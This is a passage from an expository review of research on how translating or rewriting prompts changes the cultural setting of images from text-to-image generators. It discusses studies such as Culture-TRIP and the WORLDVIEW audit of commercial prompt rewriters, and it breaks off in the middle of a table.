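*CuRe* suggests a way to find out which names need an added description without collecting real photographs. It uses an image encoder to compare images made from the name alone with images made from the category alone. "Pierogi" and "dumpling" produced similar pictures, with a score of 0.83, while "banku" and "dumpling" scored only 0.49. The method is rough. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, its scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.38 with the raters' judgements of similarity, and it would not flag a generic dumpling drawn in place of a specific dish. But it would flag a picture of a bank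 drawn for "banku", which is enough for a service to decide when to add a description.

### Looking the term up and expanding the prompt

A translator may not know what banku looks like either. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks the term up first and then has a language model write the description. It is based on the "culture capsule", a 1960s idea from language teaching that explains an unfamiliar custom or object to learners through its background and appearance.

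The method first searches Wikipedia for the term, then the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. The language model, LLaMA-3-70B, adds the information to the prompt. It then scores its own text out of 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, historical background, purpose, visual details, and comparison with a better-known object. If the total is 40 or less, it writes feedback and tries again, up to five times.

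An early draft for *hangari*, a Korean earthenware jar, described its use for fermenting soybean and chilli pastes. It scored 34, with only 4 points for comparison. The next draft added that the jar has a rounded body, a narrow neck and two small handles, and compared it to a Japanese *donabe* and to Chinese fermentation vessels. This draft scored 44, so the process stopped.

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on 25 terms from each of eight countries, using only Stable Diffusion 2 to generate images. They placed every term in 50 sentence templates, which gave 10,000 prompts. Sixty-six raters ranked four images at a time from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Each rater came from the country in question or had at least three years' experience of its culture. The table gives the average ranks.

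| Question | Plain prompt | Looked-up facts, no refinement | Refined for clarity, background and purpose | Refined for appearance and comparison too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents the culture | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Looks natural | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Is inoffensive | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.46 | 2.13 |
| Matches the original sentence | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

The full method came first on every question. With looked-up facts alone, the image matched the original sentence slightly less well than with the plain prompt, presumably because the facts brought in irrelevant material. Explaining background and purpose hardly changed how well the image represented the culture. The clear gain in cultural representation came in the last column, which adds appearance and comparison. This makes sense because a generator can draw a narrow neck but not the fact that people wear something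 on formal occasions. Since appearance and comparison were added together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Jeong and colleagues report that the full method was rated 18.84% higher than the plain prompt, based on the improvement in average rank over the four questions, from 2.71 to 2.20. In direct comparisons, the full method beat the plain prompt 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Raters only ranked the images, so the best of four could still be a poor picture of a hangari.

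The benefit was greater for rare terms. Jeong and colleagues counted how often each term appears in a filtered version of the English captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2. *Rouladenklammer*, a German clip for holding rolled meat together, doesn't appear, while *siheyuan*, a Chinese courtyard house, appears 408 times and *hanfu*, traditional Chinese dress, 107,289 times. The average improvement was 11% higher for the rarer half of the terms than for the more common half, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0033). The improvement was smallest and most variable for terms in the second most common quarter, where the researchers suggest that extra information may harm the image. A service would therefore do better to expand only the terms that are rare in its generator's training data.

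Some expanded prompts show how a look-up can go wrong. For the Pakistani term *degchi*, a cooking pot, the Wikipedia search returned an article about a fermented soybean product, and the web search returned shopping pages that described Indian kitchenware. The final prompt called the degchi a traditional Indian cooking pot. People in both countries use one, but a Pakistani user could easily get an image of an Indian kitchen. For *masala dabba*, an Indian spice box, the final prompt mentioned "carefully arranged cups", the secrets of the recipe and the generations who had owned the box. It didn't specify the box's shape or material, so the generator could draw almost any container.

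Comparisons carry a similar risk. Adding "similar to the Japanese donabe" may help if the generator can depict a donabe, but it also puts the word "Japanese" into a prompt for a Korean jar. The generator can't separate the comparison from the description, so the image may be close to what it would have produced if a translator had replaced the Korean term with "donabe".

Expansion can also make a prompt too long for the encoder. The expanded prompt for Chinese jade art has 83 words, which exceeds the encoder's 77-token limit, so its end is cut off. The lost sentence only praised the enduring appeal of jade art, but a long prompt from a user could lose important details.

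Bayramli and colleagues also tried expansion, using detailed prompts written by GPT-4, but came to the opposite conclusion. They report, without figures, that GPT-4 sometimes made up details, which led to inaccurate images, and that simple prompts tended to give more accurate images. The two findings may be compatible, since Culture-TRIP's language model worked from text it had looked up, and its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, is older than those in CultDiff and probably needed more help from the prompt.

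Both methods also work without checking the generated image. LLaMA-3-70B gave the second hangari description 44 points without access to the image Stable Diffusion generated from it. A system that generated an image, compared it with a real photograph of the jar and then revised the description could detect when the image showed a generic pot, but it would have to generate several extra images for each prompt.

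## The local setting that translation removes

A careful translator knows to explain *banku* because it looks foreign in an English sentence, but sees nothing to explain in the Hindi word *shaadi*, which translates exactly as "wedding". Someone who asks in Hindi for a picture of a wedding probably has an Indian wedding in mind and sees no need to mention India. The English word doesn't suggest India, so the generator draws its default wedding, quite possibly with a bride in white and a tiered cake.

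Probabilities give a compact way to describe the loss. Let $g$ stand for the setting of a picture, such as India or the United States. The images for a prompt $s$ are then a mixture:

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid s)\, p(x \mid s, g)$$

The generator never calculates $P(g \mid s)$ as a separate step, but the mix of settings in its images depends on the prompt. Translating the Hindi prompt replaces $P(g \mid s)$ with $P(g \mid T(s))$, which may give India far less weight. Adding "in India" should bring India's weight close to 1 in either language.

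### One wedding, four prompts

To measure how much of the setting comes from the language, an experiment needs four versions of the prompt.

| | No place named | Place named |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | "a wedding", in Hindi | "a wedding in India", in Hindi |
| English | "a wedding" | "a wedding in India" |

Each comparison between them isolates something different.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
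|---|---|
| Hindi and English, no place named | The whole effect of a plain translation |
| Hindi and English, both naming India | The effect of the language once the setting is fixed |
| English without and with India | How far the default wedding is from an Indian one |
| Hindi without and with India | How much of the setting the Hindi prompt had failed to convey |
| Hindi without India, English with India | Whether a translator who adds the place can match the direct route |

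Comparing only the two prompts without a place can mislead, because an English-centred encoder also handles Hindi worse than English. The two prompts that name India help to separate this problem from the implied setting. If $Y$ is the share of images that look Indian, the part due to the implied setting is roughly

$$\left[Y_{\text{Hindi}} - Y_{\text{English}}\right] - \left[Y_{\text{Hindi, India}} - Y_{\text{English, India}}\right]$$

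Suppose 70% of the images look Indian for the plain Hindi prompt and 10% for the plain English one, and that naming India raises these shares to 95% and 90%. The language then makes a difference of 60 points without a named place and 5 points with one, so about 55 points come from the implied setting. This estimate is rough because the 100% ceiling compresses the difference between the prompts that name India. Someone also has to check that the images still show weddings, since a generator that responds to Hindi by drawing a street in Delhi would also score high on $Y$.

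### Early evidence that language changes the setting

Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, used a Hindi wedding as one of their examples. They put 200 short concepts, such as "wedding", "food" and "king", into the template "a photo of ___" in ten languages. They translated some prompts in full and only the concept in others, and they kept some in English but named a nationality, as in "a photo of Russian food". The study covers three of the four conditions but has no prompts in the original language that name a place. The first version tested four generators and had no human ratings. A later revision added 15 raters and two more generators, and all six generators are now old.

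The team used BLIP2, a model that answers questions about images, to identify which country each picture seemed to come from, and took the majority answer over four pictures for each prompt. The table shows how often that answer was right for two of the generators.

| Language | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.22 |
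| Greek | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Hebrew | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| English | 0.20 | 0.13 |

English prompts scored low in both generators when "American" was the expected answer. Ventura and colleagues suspect that English captions cover so much of the world that English prompts produce pictures without a clear cultural origin. An English prompt for a wedding may therefore produce one that could be anywhere more often than one that is obviously American.

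It is unclear how much of these scores comes from language alone. The paper's table describes them as averages over translated prompts, but its text takes the same averages from a chart that also includes English prompts naming the nationality. Another test scored the two kinds of prompt separately, using OpenCLIP to compare each picture with phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style". When only the concept was in the other language, Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were on average closest to the right culture for all ten languages, just as they were when an English prompt named the nationality. This is good evidence that a single foreign word can change the setting, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 also uses an OpenCLIP text encoder, so it may share the same associations as the model used to score its pictures.

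AltDiffusion did worse on this test. With translated concepts, all its errors were toward American or German culture. Ventura and colleagues attribute this to its encoder's training, which gives words with the same meaning similar vectors in different languages. If the vectors for *shaadi* and "wedding" are nearly the same, the direct route loses the implied setting much as translation does. According to Holtermann and colleagues, AltDiffusion wasn't trained on Hindi, so its high score for Hindi doesn't contradict this explanation.

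Foreign letters can shift the setting of an image even when they carry no meaning. Adding a single Arabic, Russian or German letter to "a photo of a king" gave the king features of the corresponding culture. Ventura and colleagues also searched for the meaningless strings of letters with the strongest effect. For Chinese and Hindi, the strings they found evoked the culture as reliably as naming the nationality did, although this test covered only six concepts. Similarly, the Hebrew words produced Israeli-looking scenery whatever they meant. The encoder seems to link a script to certain places, which is much cruder than inferring what a Hindi speaker would expect at a wedding.

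Prompting in the native language can also produce outdated settings. BLIP2 classified each set of pictures as having more modern or more ancient features. The score is the share classified as modern minus the share classified as ancient. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, English scored 0.26, Hindi −0.52 and Arabic −0.51. A Hindi speaker who wants a picture of a present-day wedding might get one with an Indian setting from another century. The images also showed the requested concept less clearly when more of the prompt was in a language other than English.

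### Changing the language or naming the place

Shi and colleagues tested the condition that Ventura and colleagues had left out. They gave image generators prompts in 15 languages, with and without a phrase that named or described the culture. Two vision-language models assigned each picture to one of 15 regions or marked it "unrecognisable".

| Generator | Plain prompt | With the cultural phrase |
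|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | 23% | 44% |
| PEA-Diffusion | 22% | 36% |

Among the newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 25% recognition with plain prompts and FLUX.1 only 15%. Random guessing among the 15 regions would be right about 7% of the time, so the language alone did convey some information about the region. Adding the cultural phrase raised recognition much further.

These numbers probably make both the problem and the benefit of naming the culture look larger than they are. The plain prompts include "box made of metal" and "silver milk jug". An ordinary metal box satisfies the first prompt in any language, but it counts as a failure if nobody can tell where it comes from. And phrases such as "people wearing Chinese clothes" specify something visibly Chinese, which is more than setting the scene in China.

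Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on current generators in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, where they ran all four conditions. They tested six systems, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2, and measured the social values expressed in the pictures. Each of their 960 prompts describes a situation that people could handle in different ways. For "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", the picture might show students raising their hands while the teacher leads, or a teacher leaning in to listen to one student.

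The values come from Geert Hofstede's six dimensions for comparing national cultures. One is power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal authority, and another is individualism. Three AI models looked for evidence of each orientation in every picture and decided by majority. If $n_A$ pictures support only one orientation (say, high power distance), $n_B$ only the opposite, and $n_{AB}$ both, the score is

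$$S = \frac{n_A - n_B}{n_A + n_B + n_{AB}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A change of 0.1 means the gap between $n_A$ and $n_B$ moved by ten pictures in every hundred that support either orientation. Six systems and six dimensions give 36 scores for each condition. The last column of the table counts the scores whose change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

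| What changes in the prompt | Median change | Largest change | Clear changes, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, no place named | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 |
| English to Chinese, China named | 0.07 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Adding China to an English prompt | 0.14 | 0.36 | 7 |
| Adding China to a Chinese prompt | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1 |

Switching the prompt's language changed very little. When asked in English and in Chinese for "a family setting the rules for their home", every system drew similar pictures of parents and children working on the rules together. The median change was 0.07 for Hindi and 0.08 for Thai. Lyu and colleagues tested those two languages only on the three commercial systems, because the open generators followed Hindi and Thai prompts poorly.

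Changing the named country from the United States to China had a larger effect, raising power distance by an average of 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese prompts, and lowering individualism by about 0.2. In one case, Nano Banana 2 drew a guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older host. Most pictures set in China still showed more equality than hierarchy, although China scores 80 out of 100 for power distance, twice as high as the United States, in the country survey that Lyu and colleagues use for reference.

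Naming China also made less difference to a Chinese prompt than to an English one. This may be because the Chinese prompt already implied China a little, but the effect is too small to say much. When the prompt named no place, the values were generally closer to those for the United States than to those for China, especially in English. This American default also appears in services that add place details themselves. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found that these services mark the American context least.

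This study is the strongest evidence against the idea that prompting in the native language preserves the local setting. But values are only part of a setting. A Chinese prompt could put the family in a Shanghai flat with dumplings on the table without changing how the parents treat their children, and the score would stay the same. The prompts also began as English questions, and the translators were told not to adapt them culturally. Some of the systems rewrite prompts internally, so a few of the "Chinese" pictures may have come from English text. Five reviewers from the team's own laboratory checked the automatic labels on only 20 pictures and agreed with them about 80% of the time.

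The 2023 and 2026 results may both be right. A single word such as "wedding" leaves almost everything about a picture open, while a described situation settles more of it. The generators have also changed. An encoder that represents the meaning of a Hindi sentence more accurately may lose the old link between Hindi text and Indian pictures. In that case, prompting in the native language would gradually lose its main advantage over translation as encoders improve.

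### When the language overrides the prompt

Suppose a user asks in Hindi for a picture of a German woman. The prompt specifies the culture, so there is no reason to infer it from the language. If the generator draws a woman in a sari, the prompt's language has overridden the user's description.

Holtermann and colleagues tested seven generators in 14 languages to measure this error, which they call "surface over semantics" (SoS). Surface again means the language or script, and semantics means what the prompt describes. They combined 171 cultural identities with "person", "woman" and "man" in three slightly different wordings, which gave 1,539 prompts per language. Native speakers translated the prompts from English, and each generator made one image per prompt.

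The measure compares pictures only with other pictures. Let $v$ be the vector of an image made from a prompt in language $\ell$ about culture $c$. Let $\bar{v}_c$ be the average vector of all images for that culture, whatever the language, and $\bar{v}_{\ell}$ the average for all images from that language, whatever the culture. Then

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\bar{v}_c, v) - \cos(\bar{v}_{\ell}, v)$$

For the German woman requested in Hindi, a positive score means the image looks more like the other pictures of Germans, and a negative score means it looks more like the other pictures from Hindi prompts, whoever those prompts asked for. To check the score, three people from different countries chose the best-fitting of five cultures for each of 450 images. The score agreed with their majority choice 74% of the time, or 79% when images from English prompts were excluded.

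Six of the seven generators had a negative average, from −0.007 for Kandinsky-3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The seventh, AltDiffusion, averaged 0.05, which fits its encoder's training to represent different languages similarly. But it too followed the language more in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training hadn't covered.

Holtermann and colleagues also report that every generator except AltDiffusion had a strong surface tendency in at least two languages. They call a tendency strong if it falls in the most negative quarter of all generator-language pairs, so about a quarter of the pairs will count as strong however small the problem is. The finding shows that the worst cases are spread over most of the generators, but not how bad those cases are.

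A negative score doesn't distinguish a stereotype from plain failure, either. Kandinsky-3 produces butterflies for many prompts in the same language, whichever culture the prompt names, and these would count as following the language. So the team also had a vision-language model describe the images and looked for words unusually common in the descriptions for each prompt language. Even for AltDiffusion, which followed the stated culture best, "saree" appeared in over 16% of the descriptions for Hindi prompts, though only a handful of the 171 identities could plausibly call for one. More than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images for Amharic prompts were described with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". FLUX.1's images for Chinese prompts included 62% of the visual stereotypes of Chinese people in a published list.

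The effect of language was stronger for women than for men in Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. It also appeared in prompts for houses, which gave very similar scores across languages and cultures (a correlation of 0.88).

Translating first should probably help when a Hindi prompt asks for a German woman. The English phrase "a German woman" keeps the full meaning, and the generator no longer has Hindi text to associate with saris. Translation therefore removes a hint about the setting that is useful when the user left the setting open but harmful when the user named a different one.

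This error may be fading in newer systems. When Lyu and colleagues compared English and Chinese prompts that both set the scene in the United States, the median change was again only 0.07, and none of the 36 changes was statistically significant. Writing in Chinese didn't noticeably override the American setting, at least on values.

### Should every language get the same wedding?

Researchers agree that a generator should draw a German woman when the prompt asks for one. They disagree about prompts that name no place.

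One view is that a prompt and its accurate translation ask for the same thing, so they should produce the same kind of picture. Holtermann and colleagues describe this as the intuitive expectation, and some consistency metrics give higher scores when it is met. Users in different countries can then share prompts and expect similar results, and writing in Hindi doesn't by itself add a sari to the picture. A person's language is also weak evidence of what they want to see, particularly for subjects such as a metal box.

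Shi and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that language carries cultural connotations, so pictures should contain things typical of the place where people speak it. A generator that draws the same wedding for every language in practice draws the English default, which treats users unequally. An American gets a familiar wedding from a two-word prompt, while an Indian has to add "in India" every time.

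A typical picture can turn into a stereotype, so Shi and colleagues require that cultural details suit the context and roughly match how common they are in reality. Red is a reasonable guess for a bride's dress in a Hindi prompt, but putting the staff of an ordinary office in wedding clothes would break the rule. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how people in each country dress for work. The ancient-looking pictures that Ventura and colleagues found suggest that training images are a poor source of that knowledge.

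A generator could also draw from the same mix of weddings whatever the language of the prompt. If the mix followed the world's population, about one picture in six would show an Indian wedding. No country would be the default, but a Hindi speaker who wanted an Indian wedding would get some other kind about five times in six.

Holtermann and colleagues think that whether images should be the same across languages depends on the prompt, and they contrast "house of the president" with "a medieval knight". Someone who asks in Finnish for the president's house probably means the one in Helsinki, but an English translation may well produce the White House because it removes the setting that identifies the building. A knight, however, should look like a knight in any language, so a Japanese speaker who asks for one should not get a samurai.

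This position seems the most convincing, though it is hard to build into a generator. "A wedding" falls somewhere between the president's house and the knight, as do "breakfast", "a classroom" and "a police officer". Shi and colleagues found a small group of units in PEA-Diffusion's text encoder that respond to culture. Amplifying them raised recognition of the right culture from 22% to 34% for prompts that didn't mention it, and switching them off lowered recognition even for prompts that did. A service could in principle let users adjust the strength of the cultural details instead of deciding for everyone.

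### A migrant, a bilingual user and a shared language

A woman who grew up in Jaipur and now lives in Toronto might write two Hindi prompts, one for an invitation to her cousin's wedding in Jaipur and one for a poster about her daughter's school. She wants the invitation to show India and the poster to show Canada. A generator that always infers the setting from the prompt's language would get the poster wrong, and one that always uses its default setting for English prompts would probably get the invitation wrong.

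Her own wedding in Toronto would be even harder to depict, because the location and the customs come from different countries. Adding "in Toronto" to the translation could easily remove the Indian customs along with the Indian location. She would do better to describe both the customs and the location. *When Cultures Meet* (2025), which tests pictures that combine people and landmarks from different cultures, found that detailed prompts help and that English prompts scored higher than prompts in other languages. A detailed English description is therefore probably her best option.

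A bilingual user may write in English on an office computer and in Hindi on a phone simply because of the keyboards. If the language controls the setting, the wedding changes even though the user didn't intend it to. Someone who knows about the effect could choose Hindi to get an Indian scene. But in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, naming the country changed the values in the pictures more than switching the language did, and naming the country had an effect in both languages.

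When a language is spoken in many countries, it isn't clear which country's setting the generator should follow. A Spanish prompt for a wedding might come from Mexico, Spain, Colombia or Argentina, so $P(g \mid s)$ should be spread over all of them. Ventura and colleagues count "Spanish" as the correct nationality for Spanish prompts, so a picture of a Mexican wedding may have lowered the Spanish score even if a Mexican user would have wanted it. For Arabic they use the single label "Arab", which covers Morocco, Iraq and Saudi Arabia. A generator tuned to score well on such labels could give Mexican users pictures of weddings in Spain.

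Prompts originally written in English have the same problem. A Nigerian in Lagos who types "a wedding" in English probably has a Nigerian wedding in mind, but the generator is no more likely to draw one than if the prompt had come from Ohio. Ventura and colleagues treat American as the main nationality for English and add British, Canadian, Irish, South African and Australian in a further analysis, but they include neither Nigerian nor Indian.

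A translator that adds a place is therefore guessing, and the guess is more reliable for some languages than for others. Adding "in Finland" to a Finnish prompt for a wedding is fairly safe. For a Spanish prompt, any single country would be wrong for most Spanish speakers, so a service would do better to ask the user which country they mean.

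## Translation and rewriting inside commercial image services

Commercial image services rarely ask users before revising their prompts. The revision can determine both the language of the prompt and the setting of the picture before the user sees anything.

### What a rewriter adds

A rewriter adds details to a prompt as well as translating it. Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, part of the Imagen documentation, gives a sample prompt for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewriter produces a different paragraph for each of two images, adding a tailored tuxedo to one, a black jacket to the other, and a white shirt and bow tie to both. "Formal clothes" could also mean a kimono or a Nigerian agbada, but a generator that receives the word "tuxedo" will probably draw one.

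OpenAI's developer guide gives a shorter example. The original prompt asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly".

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says prompt revision is meant to make images better and more diverse and to add safety guidance, without changing the user's intent. Diversity was a particular concern with DALL-E 3 because, without revision, the generator drew mostly young white women when prompted for people.

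If $R$ is the rewriter, the image comes from

$$x \sim p(x \mid E(R(s)))$$

A rewriter $R$ can preserve information that a plain translator $T$ loses. The Basque and Japanese prompts for a small kitchen had the same English translation, but a rewriter that receives the Japanese text could write "a small Japanese kitchen". It could also add a paper lantern that the user didn't request. The generator would then treat the lantern and the kitchen alike, because nothing in $E(R(s))$ marks which details came from the user.

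Users can seldom see how a service revised their prompt. As Aleksandra Urman and colleagues explain in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, some services return the revised prompt to developers through their API but don't show it on their websites. Around March 2026, xAI, the company behind Grok, began returning an empty field to developers in place of the revised prompt, though it still revised prompts. Google returns the rewritten text for Imagen only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words.

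### What the companies document about languages

Google is the most explicit of the three large providers about translation. According to a 2025 note in Google's *Set text prompt language*, Imagen models "support only English natively", and Google translates prompts from several other languages. The listed languages are Chinese (in two scripts), French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Google passes prompts in any other language to Imagen unchanged. It warns that this may lead to "unexpected output", and the service returns no error code.

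By that account, a Finnish prompt should reach Imagen in Finnish. Yet when Urman and colleagues tested Imagen 4, every revised prompt came back in English, including those for Finnish, Hungarian and Romanian, none of which is on Google's list. The rewriter most likely translated them while adding detail. Imagen thus seems to have had two separate steps that could translate a prompt, and a developer could switch off only the rewriter by setting an option called "enhancePrompt" to false. If Google's language rules applied to Imagen 4 as described, the combinations would work like this:

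| Original prompt | Rewriter on (the default) | Rewriter off |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, on Google's list | English with added detail | English translation |
| Finnish, not on the list | English with added detail | The Finnish text itself |

Switching off the rewriter would therefore have sent a Finnish user's prompt untranslated to a model that officially supports only English. Google warns that image quality may suffer without the rewriter but doesn't mention the loss of translation.

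Google has since closed Imagen on its Gemini API and directs developers to its Nano Banana models. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends 15 languages "for best performance" and describes no translation step. According to Google's *Gemini image generation limitations*, the recommended languages for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were only English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi, while Gemini 3 Pro Image has all 15. The longer list may mean that the newer model handles more languages directly, but Google could also be translating prompts without disclosing it. Some entries name a regional variety, such as Mexican Spanish or Egyptian Arabic, but Google doesn't explain whether prompts in other varieties, such as European Spanish, work less well.

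According to OpenAI's developer guide for its image generation tool, a general language model, such as GPT-5.5, automatically revises the prompt before a separate image model generates the image. Developers can read the revised prompt in the "revised_prompt" field. The guide doesn't describe a way to turn revision off or specify the language of the revised prompt.

Adobe announced in July 2023 that its Firefly image generator accepted prompts in more than 100 languages (Adobe, 2023). Adobe now says only that Firefly supports "various languages" and doesn't explain whether Firefly translates them. Unlike Imagen, Firefly warns users about unsupported languages. The warning sometimes appears for short English prompts too, and Adobe suggests rewriting these with three or more words. Firefly also offers models from other companies, including Google and OpenAI, so the same prompt may be processed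 differently depending on which model the user picks.

### The WORLDVIEW audit

Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a collection of 8,960 prompts, to see what rewriters actually write, as opposed to the intended behavior described in company documents. It starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, from housing to policing. The other prompts add a place and use the language of that place, as in "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. The team translated them with Google Translate, and native speakers checked the translations. The collection covers 15 languages and 31 pairings of language and place. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian.

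The team submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026. DALL-E 3 and Imagen returned revised prompts only in English. GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in other languages, a share that ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the pairing and the topic. Of the 8,960 original prompts, 1,400 were in English. If GPT-Image left those in English, it returned roughly 62% of the rest in languages other than English.

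That percentage may not apply to ordinary use. GPT-Image lets developers choose the revision model, and the team chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to save money. They also put "Generate an image of this:" before every prompt. An English instruction could easily lead a language model to answer in English, so the share in other languages might have been higher without it.

DALL-E 3 also refused some prompts before producing any revised text, at rates that varied by place. It refused 72% of the political prompts for China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, but fewer than 17% for the English-speaking places. The prompts for China were in Chinese as well as about China, so these figures don't show whether the refusals were due to the language, the place or both.

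### The United States as the default

The first of the audit's two scores measures how far naming a place changes the revised prompt. Let $r_{p,0}$ be the vector of the revised text for prompt $p$ in English with no place, and $r_{p,c}$ the vector for the same prompt with language and place $c$. The Contextual Markedness Score is

$$\text{CMS}(p, c) = 1 - \cos(r_{p,0},\, r_{p,c})$$

averaged over all prompts for that pairing. The team first translated GPT-Image's non-English texts into English. A score near 0 means that the rewriter writes nearly the same thing whether or not the prompt names the place. Linguists call such a default "unmarked".

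The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, with places in the Middle East and North Africa close behind. A high score can be appropriate, because a living room in Morocco ought to differ from one in Ohio. The inequality is that the default images already resemble American ones, so Americans don't have to name their country to get them.

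Translation could have inflated the scores for other languages. A Finnish prompt passed through Google Translate and back into English, and each step might have changed the wording a little, while the American prompts stayed in English. But translation can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany had the third-lowest score, below Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

### Snow for Finland and pyramids for Egypt

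A rewriter could add a lot of detail about Finland and still vary it sensibly from prompt to prompt. The second score, the Cultural Flattening Score, looks for the opposite, a small set of words that turns up whatever the topic. It uses only words that the rewriter added, and leaves out place names. A standard weighting method called TF-IDF gives each word a high value if it is common for one pairing but rare for the others. The score then averages two shares:

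$$\text{CFS}(c) = \frac{\text{Prev}(c) + \text{Spread}(c)}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive, meaning its value is above the 75th percentile for that system. Spread is the share of the 280 prompts that contain at least one of the pairing's ten most distinctive words.

Swiss and Nordic prompts scored highest. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image, and prompts in all three Swiss languages scored above 0.48 in every system. Only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary for these places was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

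Urman and colleagues average prevalence and spread using the arithmetic mean, which lets a high share on one make up for a low share on the other. They argue that flattening requires both to be high, and they chose this mean to penalise an imbalance. But a place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 gets 0.55, the same as a place with 0.55 on both. A geometric mean would give the first place only 0.42. The high Swiss scores therefore mostly reflect spread, which is still a fair sign of repetition.

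The words themselves are easier to judge. The table lists the four most distinctive ones for several pairings.

| Place and language | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image 1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | nordic, snowy, winter, snow | pine, nordic, snow, birch |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, palm, arab, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas |
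| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, alpine, mountain, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel | picado, papel, talavera, mural | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper |

*Koshary* is an Egyptian dish of rice, lentils and pasta; feluccas are Nile sailing boats; and *papel picado* is Mexican cut-paper bunting. These are more specific than a pyramid or a cactus, so the lists aren't uniformly crude. The United States has clichés too, including the eagle, but its rewritten prompts repeat them less often.

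Rewriting can add details that the user didn't ask for. DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt for a picture of an Australian opposition politician. When the prompt asked for someone doing sports in Egypt, it described a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids behind. GPT-Image's rewriter placed a Finnish lawyer in front of "snow-dusted buildings", although the prompt didn't mention winter.

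### Whether the rewriting causes the clichés in the pictures

Across the three services, on average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the images were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't show which words the image model would have illustrated without a rewriter. For example, an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt isn't revised.

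Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open generators with no built-in rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described each image, and the team compared the descriptions. They used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so that differences between languages couldn't affect the result.

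The revised prompts made the images differ more from those generated with no place named. The increase was statistically significant for all four places in FLUX.2 and for three in SDXL. The exception in SDXL was India, where the image models already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts. The revised prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The table shows how often some of the words appeared in the image descriptions.

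| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These values aren't comparable with the earlier text scores. The value for British images from FLUX.2 is 1.29, but an average of two shares can't exceed 1, so the team probably added prevalence and spread here without halving the sum. Halving it wouldn't change the percentage increases.

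This is good evidence that revised text can put clichés into images, because the paired design holds the image model constant. It is less certain how much the same text changes GPT-Image's own pictures, since that service uses neither of the open generators. The test also lacks a comparison with equally long prompts that add ordinary details, such as the colour of a wall. That comparison would show whether the clichés come from expanding a short prompt at all or from the details this rewriter chose.

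### Translation and revision in Switzerland

The main test leaves out translation, so Urman and colleagues added a smaller test for Switzerland. They generated images for the 280 everyday prompts from three texts: the German, French or Italian version; an English version with "in Switzerland" added; and GPT-Image's revision of that English version. SDXL and FLUX.2 again received the text directly.

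| What changes | Median distance, SDXL | Median distance, FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
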